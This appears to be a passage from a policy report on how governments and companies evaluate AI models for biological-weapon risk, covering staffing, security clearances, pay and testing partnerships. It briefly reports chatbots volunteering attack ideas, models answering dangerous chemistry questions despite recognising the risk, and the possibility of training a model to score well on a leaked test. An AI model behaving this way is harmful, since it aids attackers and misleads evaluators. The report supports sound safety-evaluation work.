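In January 2025, however, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warned in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* against overestimating how often an evaluation needs a clearance. They accepted that private firms find it hard to use classified material on a large scale and have no access to the most sensitive material. But much biological testing measures whether a model can guide someone through a method or find out what went wrong, and this involves nothing secret. The view is not disinterested, because one of the paper's fifteen authors, Seth Donoughe, worked at SecureBio, which builds such tests without classified data.

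In one of the paper's examples, testers examine and attack a model with almost no restrictions to find out whether it gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Thurnherr and colleagues would give this evaluation to government institutes, since it may need classified information. For another example, an uplift trial that measures how much a model helps people with public knowledge, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

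Much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons has come from people working with public information. The Boston laboratory trial needed no classified data, and it produced evidence that intelligence agencies could not have found in their files. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later went through the participants' transcripts to find out why the models had helped so little.

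University scientists have found worrying behaviour too. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot for its developer. The chatbot gave him ideas about an attack that he had not thought to ask for. The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm.

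The two sides could both be right about what the model wrote and still disagree about how dangerous it was. Relman didn't need a security clearance to recognise a troubling answer. But whether the answer would help a particular group depends on what that group already knows, and neither he nor the companies could look that up.

An evaluation is easier to divide up if one takes its judgements separately.

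| Judgement | Does it need secrets? | Who can help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model troubleshoot a laboratory method? | No | Virologists who write and check questions |
| Do beginners succeed more often with the model? | No | Researchers who run uplift trials |
| Where did past weapons programmes get stuck? | Mostly not | Historians, with closed files adding some cases |
| Is a harmless task a fair substitute for a dangerous one? | Sometimes | Microbiologists, including some from licensed laboratories |
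| Would present defences detect or contain an attack? | Often | Biodefence and public health laboratories |
| Who is trying now, and what do they still lack? | Yes | Intelligence agencies and police forces |
| How likely is an attempt? | Yes, though secrets may not settle it | Intelligence analysts, with a wide margin of error |

A simple formula shows how the open and secret parts fit together. Let N be the number of groups that will attempt an attack, p₀ each group's chance of success without the model, and p₁ its chance with the model. The expected number of extra successes is:

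N × (p₁ − p₀)

Researchers can use proxy tasks and volunteers to estimate roughly how much a model raises a group's chance of success. The number of groups that will try has to come largely from intelligence. If a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%, the expected number of extra successes is 0.06 with two groups and 1.2, twenty times as many, with forty.

If the model gives no help, the part in brackets is zero and N makes no difference. Evaluators can therefore run open tests first and use secret information mainly for models that show a real effect. This saves cleared specialists' time, but it has a serious weakness because the chances of success depend on who the attackers are. If a real group has good biologists but nobody who understands production, a trial that tests beginners on cell culture may find no uplift even though the model gives the group exactly the help it needs.

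It is probably best to have a few cleared people review the threat model before open testing starts and the results afterwards. This takes far fewer clearances than vetting everyone who writes or grades questions. Without revealing their reasons, the reviewers could say that a scenario leaves out an important kind of attacker, or ask for one more set of questions among several so that the request does not stand out. The 2024 memorandum gave the Department of Homeland Security the similar role of supplying threat information, judging whether proposed tests were feasible, and helping interpret the results.

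Some arguments for government testing do not depend on access to secrets. Thurnherr and colleagues also gave weight to conflicts of interest, which outside evaluators can have too if they depend on AI companies for work. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but a university team without security clearances can also be independent. Tests built from open sources can still produce sensitive results. For example, a list of the steps where a model gives the best help might contain no classified facts and still be useful to an attacker.

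### Regulators and states without their own intelligence

The EU AI Office has very little secret information. It can demand documents from companies and test their models, or appoint outside experts to test them, but the EU has no spy service to tell it who might misuse the models. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and a member state can withhold information if it believes sharing it would harm its essential security interests.

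Given the division above, the office can still do much of the work itself. It can commission question sets and uplift trials, and employ historians and former inspectors. For the rest, it could ask several member states to comment on the same threat model. Their agencies might refuse to explain their objections, but if three of them independently objected to the same assumption, the office would have good reason to change that assumption.

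Hersman wrote that the United States and Britain know far more about these threats than most other countries, and that limited foreign access to the leading models will widen the gap. She suggested first linking existing bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and later perhaps including the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Export control laws can forbid sharing weapons-related findings even with close allies. According to Hersman, an AI company that shares controlled findings risks civil penalties and criminal charges, so it is safer for the company not to share them.

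Thurnherr and colleagues thought it might be desirable for institutes in countries with leading AI companies to run the most critical tests for others. A small country then wouldn't have to pay for its own classified programme, but it would have to trust conclusions it couldn't check, from a government that may want its own companies to do well abroad.

The small country can reduce that risk by asking only how much money, training and time the testers assumed an attacker would have, and not for their sources or the name of the group they had in mind. It can also have its own virologists repeat the unclassified tests. If they get much the same results as the larger country's institute, it has some reason to trust the rest. The small country's police may also know of local groups that no foreign agency has noticed, so the larger country may learn something too.

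## Why governments struggle to hire and keep these people

Even if only part of an evaluation needs secret intelligence, governments have to employ people who can understand that intelligence and judge the biology. To hire a virologist, an agency has to find one who meets its citizenship or residence rules, can pass vetting, fits an official job description and will accept the salary, and then it has to give her reasons to stay. Britain and the United States lose candidates at different steps, and in late 2026 the American testing centre had no openings.

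### A small pool and several employers

The chemical and biological team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had "around 20 people" in May 2026, according to AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, a job advert for the team's joint head. No newer headcount seems to be public. In August, AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* listed the team's main professions as machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists and bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and policy specialists. That averages roughly three people per profession, so one resignation could remove a third of the team's knowledge of a field.

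In August, AISI wanted to hire a scientist with hands-on experience with AI models of biology, a strong background in machine learning, and enough knowledge of molecular biology or a related subject to tell whether a result made sense. Drug companies also want people with this combination of skills. A virologist who had spent her career doing laboratory work would not have qualified, although the team needs people like her too.

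AI companies look for specialists with long experience. In June 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* and would let the right person work remotely from anywhere in the United States. According to a job board's copy of the notice, OpenAI wanted at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. For its *Product Policy, Biosecurity Policy Manager* post, it asks for at least seven years in biosecurity, biodefence or a related field. Few places outside armed forces, defence laboratories and their contractors offer eight years of such technical work, so AI companies are partly recruiting people trained by governments.

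### Citizenship, residence and vetting

CAISI employs only US citizens, and they must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the scientific workforce, since many postdoctoral researchers in American biology laboratories are foreign nationals.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) may accept people of any nationality, but everyone in its chemical and biological team must pass Developed Vetting (DV), the British clearance for regular access to the most sensitive material. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, current in November 2026, DV applicants must have lived in the UK for at least five of the last ten years, including twelve months in a row. AISI sponsors the application, so candidates do not need a clearance beforehand.

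The residence rule can exclude scientists for working abroad, which is often how they build a career. A British virologist who has spent the last six years at an American laboratory can't apply, because she has at most four years of recent residence, although a French virologist who moved to London six years ago can.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has changed its hiring terms during 2026, and they vary between posts. The May notice required only the lower Security Check (SC) and ruled out visa sponsorship. In August, AISI asked for SC first and DV later, and told applicants that DV typically required around ten years of residence. The *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* post in September was open only to British nationals. The five-year rule in the November notice admits people whom the August wording would have discouraged, though being eligible to apply for DV does not guarantee getting it.

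Nobody outside the British government can say exactly how long Developed Vetting (DV) takes now. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gave the target as completing 85% of cases within 95 days. The vetting agency last met that target in May 2021, and in April 2022 it finished only 7% of cases on time. This had risen to 54% by November 2022, but renewals were then taking 255 days on average.

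The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the UK's security vetting agency had completed a recovery programme in April 2024 and now consistently met its targets (Jarvis 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). When another MP asked for the average processing time, he did not give one (Jarvis 2025, *Vetting*). In 2026 he again declined to release detailed figures, and said the time depends on how complex a person's background is (Jarvis 2026, *Defence*).

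If the target still covers only 85% of applicants, the agency can meet it while the other 15% wait far longer. A scientist who has foreign colleagues and foreign funding and has lived in several countries is more likely than most to be in that 15%.

American figures are more readily available but cover a different group, contractors. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported that a Top Secret clearance took 227 days in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, and a Secret clearance took 156 days. These figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and waits for government employees may differ.

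A 227-day wait for clearance is much longer than an evaluation, which lasts a few weeks. A specialist who applied in mid-April 2026, when SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5, would have received her clearance around the end of November. By then OpenAI had released at least two newer models. An agency therefore has to clear specialists before it knows what they will test.

### Jobs that a virologist cannot get

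An official job description can exclude a biologist who meets every other requirement. NIST's testing centre, then still called CAISI, advertised for technical staff under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants. Its notice cites a "severe shortage of candidates". Such a shortage is one of the legal conditions for using the authority, and the phrase describes occupations at NIST in general, so it is not evidence of a shortage of virologists.

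The job was in the Frontier Assessment team, which works with other teams on biosecurity and chemical weapons. Applicants needed experience related to information technology and at least a year of specialised experience showing an understanding of machine learning or software engineering. Education could not count towards these requirements. The rules would therefore exclude a virologist with a PhD and ten years in a high-containment laboratory who lacked this experience, but could admit a software engineer with no background in biology.

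A virologist could get round this if she had spent a year working at a sufficiently senior level on software for AI evaluations, or perhaps for analysing genomes. Unpaid work counts too. The centre reads only the first two pages of a CV, so she would have to fit the evidence there, and academic scientists are used to submitting CVs many times that length.

The rules make sense for the job NIST was filling. The federal government has separate job categories for biologists and microbiologists, where degrees count, and the centre could use those for its chemical and biological team. But an agency that wants one person to do both kinds of work has to choose one category, and that choice determines which part of the person's experience counts.

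### What the pay is worth

AISI pays well by civil service standards. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level the base is £76,475 and the allowance £68,525, so the allowance nearly doubles the salary. AISI also contributes 28.97% to a pension, but only on the base:

0.2897 × £76,475 ≈ £22,155

A contribution on the full £145,000 would be about £42,007, so splitting the pay this way lowers the contribution by almost £20,000 a year, to about 15% of total pay. That is still generous compared with many private employers, but a candidate who sees "28.97%" beside "£145,000" could easily expect nearly twice as much.

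The split also makes pay rises worth less. Between the August and November notices, the top base salary rose by £1,870 and the allowance fell by the same amount. Total pay stayed at £145,000, so the only gain was about £542 in pension contributions. Moving from the second-highest level to the highest doesn't raise the base salary.

In the United States, the best-paid post for AI evaluation in NIST's 2025 budget request paid $164,000, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers. They write that competition for staff is so strong because the skills needed to evaluate leading models are also needed to build them.

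Companies publish pay in their job notices, some of which survive as copies on job boards. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* is for a chemical or biological specialist who decides how models should handle risky questions. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) is for a biologist who helps build safeguards. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) gives OpenAI's pay in July for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* describes the equivalent job for hacking. The table converts British pay at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

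| Employer and post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, chemical and biological team, including allowance | £65,000–£145,000 (about $85,000–$189,000) |
| NIST, best-paid AI evaluation post in its 2025 budget request | $164,000 |
| OpenAI, model policy manager for chemical and biological risk | $207,000–$295,000 |
| Anthropic, biological safety research scientist | $300,000–$320,000 |
| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | $295,000–$445,000 |
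| OpenAI, researcher on cybersecurity risks | $380,000–$500,000 |

The lowest company salary in the table is higher than AISI's highest, and would stay higher unless the pound rose above about $1.43. OpenAI also gives many of its researchers shares in the company, which could be worth more than the salary. OpenAI advertised a base salary of $460,000 for a *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*, in a notice that had closed by February 2026.

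The pay gap is smaller for people who know biology but not machine learning. The top of OpenAI's pay range for a subject specialist is the bottom of its range for a researcher. A British virologist may also compare AISI with a university rather than with a company in San Francisco. British postdoctoral researchers typically earn about £40,000 to £50,000, so AISI's lowest salary level would be a substantial pay rise for most of them. Low pay therefore better explains why governments lose people who know both fields than why they lack biologists in general.

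### Reasons to leave

NIST's direct-hire notice offered little job security. The centre could require a trial year, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The appointment could be extended for up to four years without a new competition. A scientist with a permanent university post would give up a lot to take the job, particularly if her laboratory would close in her absence.

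The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the *Washington Post*'s explanation that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cited an official who said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head.

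In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described departures from the centre and quoted unnamed former officials saying staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political pressure on the results, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

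The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This gives scientists a reason to leave, because publications help them get their next job. A researcher who spends three years on unpublished evaluations may have little work to show when applying to a university.

The White House itself lost many more biosecurity staff. A *Washington Post* article from August 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, relies mainly on former officials who spoke anonymously. They said the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of President Biden's term, advising senior officials and coordinating the agencies that deal with biological threats. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, cuts and reorganisations rapidly shrank the team, and at times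 nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

According to the former officials, the replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the subject, and an Air Force doctor. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats were also broken up. The administration had promised a revised policy on screening orders for genetic material by August 2025 but had not published it a year later.

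A White House official replied that the Biden-era policy was inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on it, and that the administration was strengthening it. The official called the commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing" but did not answer questions about staffing. The former officials have reason to defend their own work, and a large team can produce a weak policy. But several of them gave similar accounts, some had worked for both presidents, and the White House official did not dispute the numbers.

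### When people change employers

The specialists who remain in the field move between a few employers. Steph Guerra, the biologist who left NIST for RAND, told RAND that she had also worked in the White House science office. She has a PhD in cancer research and said she turned to biosecurity after the COVID-19 pandemic began, about six months into her first federal job.

When she left, NIST lost someone who knew how its AI testing worked and why it worked that way. RAND gained her experience, and other evaluators can learn from it because RAND publishes much of its research. The government can still ask for her advice, but she can no longer direct its staff. Other evaluators would have learned less if she had joined an AI company, because companies keep much of their testing confidential.

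People who move from a company to a government bring knowledge that outsiders struggle to acquire, particularly how to get a model to perform at its full ability. AISI advertised its senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in its May notice. Such hires may also be loyal to a former employer or own shares in it, which could affect how they judge its models. NIST already required new staff to file a confidential financial disclosure. Selling the shares and staying out of decisions about the former employer would address most of the remaining conflict of interest. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company, as Burns's removal seems to imply, would deprive a government testing centre of some of its best candidates.

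Departures from SecureBio cause different problems. Other people can still run its tests after Seth Donoughe left in July 2026, but his judgement about which tests will still be useful for the next generation of models is harder to replace. A SecureBio question writer who joined an AI company would also know questions and marking criteria that SecureBio keeps from developers. Even if she meant no harm, her knowledge could help the company train a model that scored well on the test without being much more capable.

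Frequent moves also waste clearances. Suppose an American agency lets a new employee do unclassified work while she waits 227 days for a clearance. She can do secret work for about 69% of her time there if she leaves after two years, and about 84% if she stays for four. In Britain, AISI makes appointment conditional on clearance, so more of the delay comes before the first day of work, when a good candidate may accept another offer.

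### How the filters combine

The example in the table shows how quickly a pool can shrink. All its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of either country's real pool.

| Filter | Assumed share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with suitable practical experience | Assumed starting number | 2,000 |
| Meet the citizenship or residence rule | 60% | 1,200 |
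| Would accept vetting and pass it | 70% | 840 |
| Have enough AI experience for the job description | 25% | 210 |
| Would accept the pay | 30% | 63 |
| Are ready to change jobs this year | 20% | About 13 |

Fewer than one person in a hundred passes all the filters, although no single filter removes more than four in five. If the agency relaxed its requirement for AI experience so that 50% passed instead of 25%, the final number would double to about 25. Raising the share who pass vetting from 70% to 80% would add fewer than two people. An agency gains most from changing the filters that exclude the largest shares, where it can.

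Multiplying the filters gives only a rough estimate because they overlap. Scientists who have worked abroad are more likely to fail both the residence rule and vetting, so fewer people are excluded in total, which would make the true pool larger. But people with AI experience have the best offers from companies. If only 15% of them would accept government pay, instead of the assumed 30%, the pool falls to about six.

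Doubling the average time these specialists stay helps an agency as much as doubling the pool it hires from. To maintain a group of 20 who stay for two years on average, an agency must hire ten a year, which would take most of the 13 in the example. If they stay for four years, it needs to hire only five a year.

### Too few people or too few jobs

An employer is short of people if it has money for a job but can't hire anyone suitable. It is short of funded posts if suitable people would come but it has no job to offer them. The two problems look similar from outside because the work goes undone either way, but higher salaries won't help with the second unless the budget also grows.

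The American testing centre is short of posts. A copy of its careers page from 19 November 2026 describes six teams, including the chemical and biological one, and says that none is hiring. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Egan and colleagues proposed a larger centre costing $59.2 million a year, which would cover 100 staff, ten of them biology experts, plus computing, contracts, grants and travel. Each employee would cost about $342,000, made up of a $190,000 salary plus 80% for benefits and overheads. At that rate, the centre's entire $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing. If the centre divided its money in the same proportions as the plan, it could afford about 17 people, fewer than two of them biology experts.

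Some of the centre's past funding was also temporary. In 2024 it was promised an extra $10 million from a federal technology fund that agencies usually have to repay within five years. An agency can buy equipment with such a loan but can hardly use it to fund permanent jobs.

The White House case also concerns the posts themselves. Pay and clearance delays didn't prevent the government from finding, vetting and hiring up to 30 biosecurity specialists, but it didn't keep the team. The team was larger than AISI's whole chemical and biological team, although it made policy rather than running tests.

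Britain's problem is harder to identify. AISI has more money, advertised several jobs in 2026, and planned a large expansion of its chemical and biological work, which suggests it was looking for people rather than funds. But its November notice invites expressions of interest from people who see no suitable vacancy, so it isn't evidence that any particular job was hard to fill. If AISI published how many qualified people apply for each post and how long it takes to fill one, outsiders could tell whether residence, vetting or pay was the main obstacle.

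### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The first remedy for the United States is to fund and open some posts. Rehiring former officials would probably be the quickest way to fill them, because they know how government works and many have held clearances, but it is unclear whether they would come back. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, MeriTalk reported. This would make jobs there look more secure, though Congress would still have to fund them.

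AISI's experience offers some evidence that special pay helps. Its allowance brings total pay to a level that few civil servants reach, and the institute has recruited people from leading AI companies. Comparing AISI with NIST doesn't show how much of the difference is due to pay, because AISI also has a bigger budget, early access to models and more political backing. Making the allowance pensionable would cost up to £19,852 a year per person at the top level, or just under £400,000 a year for 20 people all at that level. That seems cheap if it persuaded even two or three of them to stay, but AISI would have to ask its staff whether they value a pension more than cash.

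The best evidence on faster clearance comes from Britain. Few DV cases there finished on time in 2022, but ministers say they now consistently do, so a government can evidently shorten the queue if it makes this a priority. According to the National Audit Office, agencies could also ask for up to 3% of their requests to go to the front. A department that submits 1,000 requests a year could move up 30, enough for a team of biosecurity testers. But the example above suggests that faster vetting would add few candidates unless many now give up while waiting.

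Fellowships bring in people who would not apply for a permanent job. At CAISSI, only the Applied Systems team takes researchers through the National Research Council's associateship programme, which has two application rounds a year. The chemical and biological team could join at little cost. However, fellows are usually early in their careers and are a limited substitute for experienced staff. The White House's junior fellow had no clearance, so could not have read the intelligence that much of the job depends on.

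Training would address the lack of AI experience, which rules out three-quarters of the remaining candidates in the example. A virologist who spent a year helping to build AI evaluations could gain the skill and experience that NIST's direct-hire notice required. Guerra, a cancer biologist, became an expert in AI evaluation, although it took her several years and several jobs. Teaching an engineer enough virology to judge laboratory work would take much longer, so it makes more sense to train biologists in AI. Companies might then hire the people the government has trained, but an agreement to stay for two or three years after the training would reduce that risk without binding anyone for long.

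Borrowing staff from elsewhere in government is quicker. AISI's May post was open to civil servants on loan and to people on secondment from approved public bodies. Scientists from the defence laboratory at Porton Down may already have the right clearance, so they could start sooner. But the laboratory loses them during the loan, and the country gains no specialists.

A reserve would let a government use scientists who want to keep their present jobs. It would vet perhaps 30 of them in advance and pay each for 20 days a year. Together they would work 600 days, less than three full-time employees working 220 days each. The reserve would be valuable because all 30 could be available at once in the three weeks before an important release. AISI's August terms would not allow this, since they required at least nine days' work a fortnight, which no one running a university laboratory could manage.

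No country appears to have tried such a reserve for testing AI models, so its usefulness is a guess. It would need 30 security clearances to get less work each year than three full-time staff would do, and anyone employed by an AI company could not take part in tests of that company's models or its rivals'. A trial with five or six university scientists would show fairly cheaply whether they can leave their laboratories at short notice.

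## How governments and companies borrow expertise

Governments and companies that can't employ enough specialists can borrow them through loans between agencies, contracts, grants and research partnerships. The terms of these arrangements determine who sees the model, who learns the result and who can stop the work.

### Four ways to build a test

Thurnherr and colleagues compared four arrangements for building evaluations. In one, a government institute builds the evaluation itself, perhaps with advice from specialists elsewhere in government. It can use secret material and doesn't depend on AI companies, but it pays for everything and does little to help outside evaluators gain experience. In another, the institute builds the evaluation jointly with contractors. The contractors bring knowledge the institute lacks, and the institute can oversee them closely, but coordination takes time and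 money.

Alternatively, a public body, a foundation or an AI company can pay a third party to work independently. Several groups can then try different approaches and repeat one another's work, although the funder has less control over quality. Finally, an AI company can build its own evaluation. It already has the skill and the model, so the work costs relatively little, but it also benefits from a reassuring result.

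Thurnherr and colleagues proposed several criteria for choosing between these arrangements. They first ask which organisations could build the test, then look for one that is quick and independent enough for the danger involved. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

The table applies six of the criteria to two tests. One measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, and the other measures whether it would give a particular terrorist group the help that group lacks.

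| Criterion | Laboratory troubleshooting | Help to a named group |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Virologists with recent laboratory experience | Analysts who follow the group, and biologists who can tell what it lacks |
| Secrecy | Low | High, since even the choice of questions could expose a source |
| Urgency | Moderate | High if the group is active |
| Access to the model | None needed while writing the questions | A version without safeguards, on a secure computer |
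| Cost | About $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test | Mostly the time of people with clearances |
| Ease of checking | Any qualified virologist can check the answers | Only people with the right clearance can |

Many organisations could build the troubleshooting test, so the choice of builder should depend on speed and independence. A funded third party is a good option. An AI company could also build one, because outside virologists could check its work. Only a government could build the test about the named group, although contractors with clearances could help.

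The government wouldn't have to write the second test from scratch. If an agency learned that a group had trouble with one laboratory skill, it could select existing troubleshooting questions on that skill and run them privately. Public tests therefore save time for people with clearances, as long as the questions are sorted by skill.

### Specialists on loan within government

CAISI is the closest American example of a government doing the testing itself. Its agreements with AI companies give it access to models before and after release, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). They also allow confidential sharing of results and waive the companies' terms of service, so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards, which could cost an ordinary customer their account.

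The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The centre's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how much biological testing it has done, because it also tests models for other abilities, such as hacking.

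Much of the biological knowledge comes from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories. Members lend specialists and equipment, help develop tests and take part in red teaming. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

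NIST's March 2026 list of taskforce members included the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, but not the CIA or the FBI. Those two agencies may have joined since, or may help informally. If neither is the case, the taskforce is better placed to judge laboratory work than to judge who might attempt an attack.

The taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies, but the public sees very little. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relays a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. Members of Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

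There are good reasons to withhold questions and transcripts, but a one-line verdict on whether a model gives beginners material help would be of little use to an attacker. Without that verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether a company released a model against the testers' advice.

NIST also runs a much more open group, the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which it restarted in May 2026. The group is part of a consortium that began with more than 280 organisations. It shares ideas about measurement and doesn't test models for the government. Organisations apply by letter, and NIST admits those with complete applications and relevant technical ability on a first-come, first-served basis.

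A large group of member organisations is an inexpensive way to spread good methods, but the fastest applicants won't necessarily be the most knowledgeable. Individual experts, such as retired weapons inspectors, would have to find an organisation to join through. The group also has too many members to safely discuss the AI answers that worry them most.

### Partners and contractors

DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026, came from a partnership between CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers and governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale asked which national security field to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked the questions.

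Scale tried the test on about 30 models. A typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they had identified that the information could serve a hostile purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, found that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although she had expected them to.

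That finding is useful to companies that train models to refuse, but it is weak evidence about uplift. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, which a set of questions for models cannot measure. FedScoop reported no score for human chemists, so it is hard to know whether 67% is high.

The partnership began in February 2025, and its first test appeared about 20 months later. Federal law does not let an agency pay its partner under this kind of research agreement, which suggests that Scale covered most of its own costs. Scale may recover those costs through later work. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop the company could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about.

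Scale also has a possible conflict of interest because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Fenkell stressed that the questions stay private so that models can't learn them. Rival developers can trust the scores only if Scale also keeps the questions from Meta.

The EU AI Office depends more heavily on contractors because it has few weapons specialists of its own. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six parts, one of them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An even split would give that part €1.5 million, slightly less than the Boston laboratory trial cost. That could pay for threat models and question sets, but probably not for a large uplift trial as well.

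Companies also borrow expertise from governments. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people with ordinary laboratory tasks such as growing cells. Los Alamos has biologists and laboratories as well as weapons designers. OpenAI lacked those laboratories and biologists, and the study gave it help from staff whose salaries it did not pay. The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so OpenAI was borrowing laboratory skill rather than weapons secrets.

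A meeting costs less than a study but produces weaker evidence. In July 2025, when OpenAI thought its models were close to its High level in biology, it invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they discussed using AI for biological defence. OpenAI has since briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to one unnamed person familiar with the meetings.

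Officials at a briefing hear what the company has chosen to present. They need their own specialists to ask difficult questions, but the White House lost most of its biosecurity staff in 2025.

### Specialists who work for everyone

AI companies were hiring outside biologists before the US government had a centre for testing AI. In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that worked on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, to red-team Claude. Rocco Casagrande, the former UN weapons inspector, founded the firm, which had long advised American agencies on biosecurity.

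Casagrande, a consultant, gave his test-tube demonstration at the White House complex in the same year. It was a good way to alert officials to a possible danger, but a poor basis for policy, because they had no testing centre that could repeat the work.

Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024, so some of the people who questioned Claude in 2023 may also have worked on the tasks Deloitte helped develop for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

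SecureBio works with both the US government and AI companies. NIST lists it among the centre's partners, along with RAND, METR and Scale. These partnerships let the centre use private tests and share versions it has improved. The same set of questions can therefore inform a company's decision about releasing a model and the government's separate assessment of that model.

| Example | Who supplies the knowledge | Who sees the model | Who sees the result | Who pays |
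|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce | Specialists from several agencies | Government testers, often with safeguards reduced | The company and national security agencies | Taxpayers |
| DualChem | Experts working with Scale, in a field that CAISSI chose | Scale's researchers | The public sees overall scores, but not the questions | Probably Scale, for most of its own work |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 | SecureBio's scientists and question writers | SecureBio, for one week | OpenAI, and the public in summary | Donors and companies support SecureBio's work |
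| Anthropic's planning trials | Biodefence experts | Anthropic and the volunteers | Anthropic, and the public in summary | Anthropic |

In the last two examples, most of what the public knows comes from the company or from an evaluator that will need the company's cooperation again.

### When evaluators need the companies' goodwill

An evaluator that depends on AI companies for money has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Suppose a small non-profit gets 40% of its income from one developer, and a worrying report would raise the chance of losing that contract from 10% to 30%. The report would cost the non-profit 8% of its income on average. The prospect of that loss might influence which tests scientists propose or how strongly they word a warning, though few would falsify a result over it.

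Thurnherr and colleagues also warned that uncertainty about legal liability could push evaluators into exploitative contracts. They suggested that governments could take on some of that liability while the field is young.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access, and without the newest models it soon has little to offer. According to SecureBio, access varies between developers, companies often decide what outsiders may test, and they have no obligation to act on the findings.

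Governments can also interrupt testers' access. Before Anthropic withdrew its Fable model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. A similar order could shut out British testers, or a foreign virologist at an American non-profit, in the middle of an evaluation.

Short notice is a separate problem. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5, which was enough to run question sets but far too short for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston. Thurnherr and colleagues pointed out that evaluators can write and check questions before a model exists. But finding the best way to question a particular model takes time with that model, so tight deadlines limit this work most.

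The hardest weakness to see from outside may be that different organisations rely on the same specialists. Suppose three organisations assess a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious hazard. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all rely on the same virologist's judgement. The public will still see three reports with the same conclusion.

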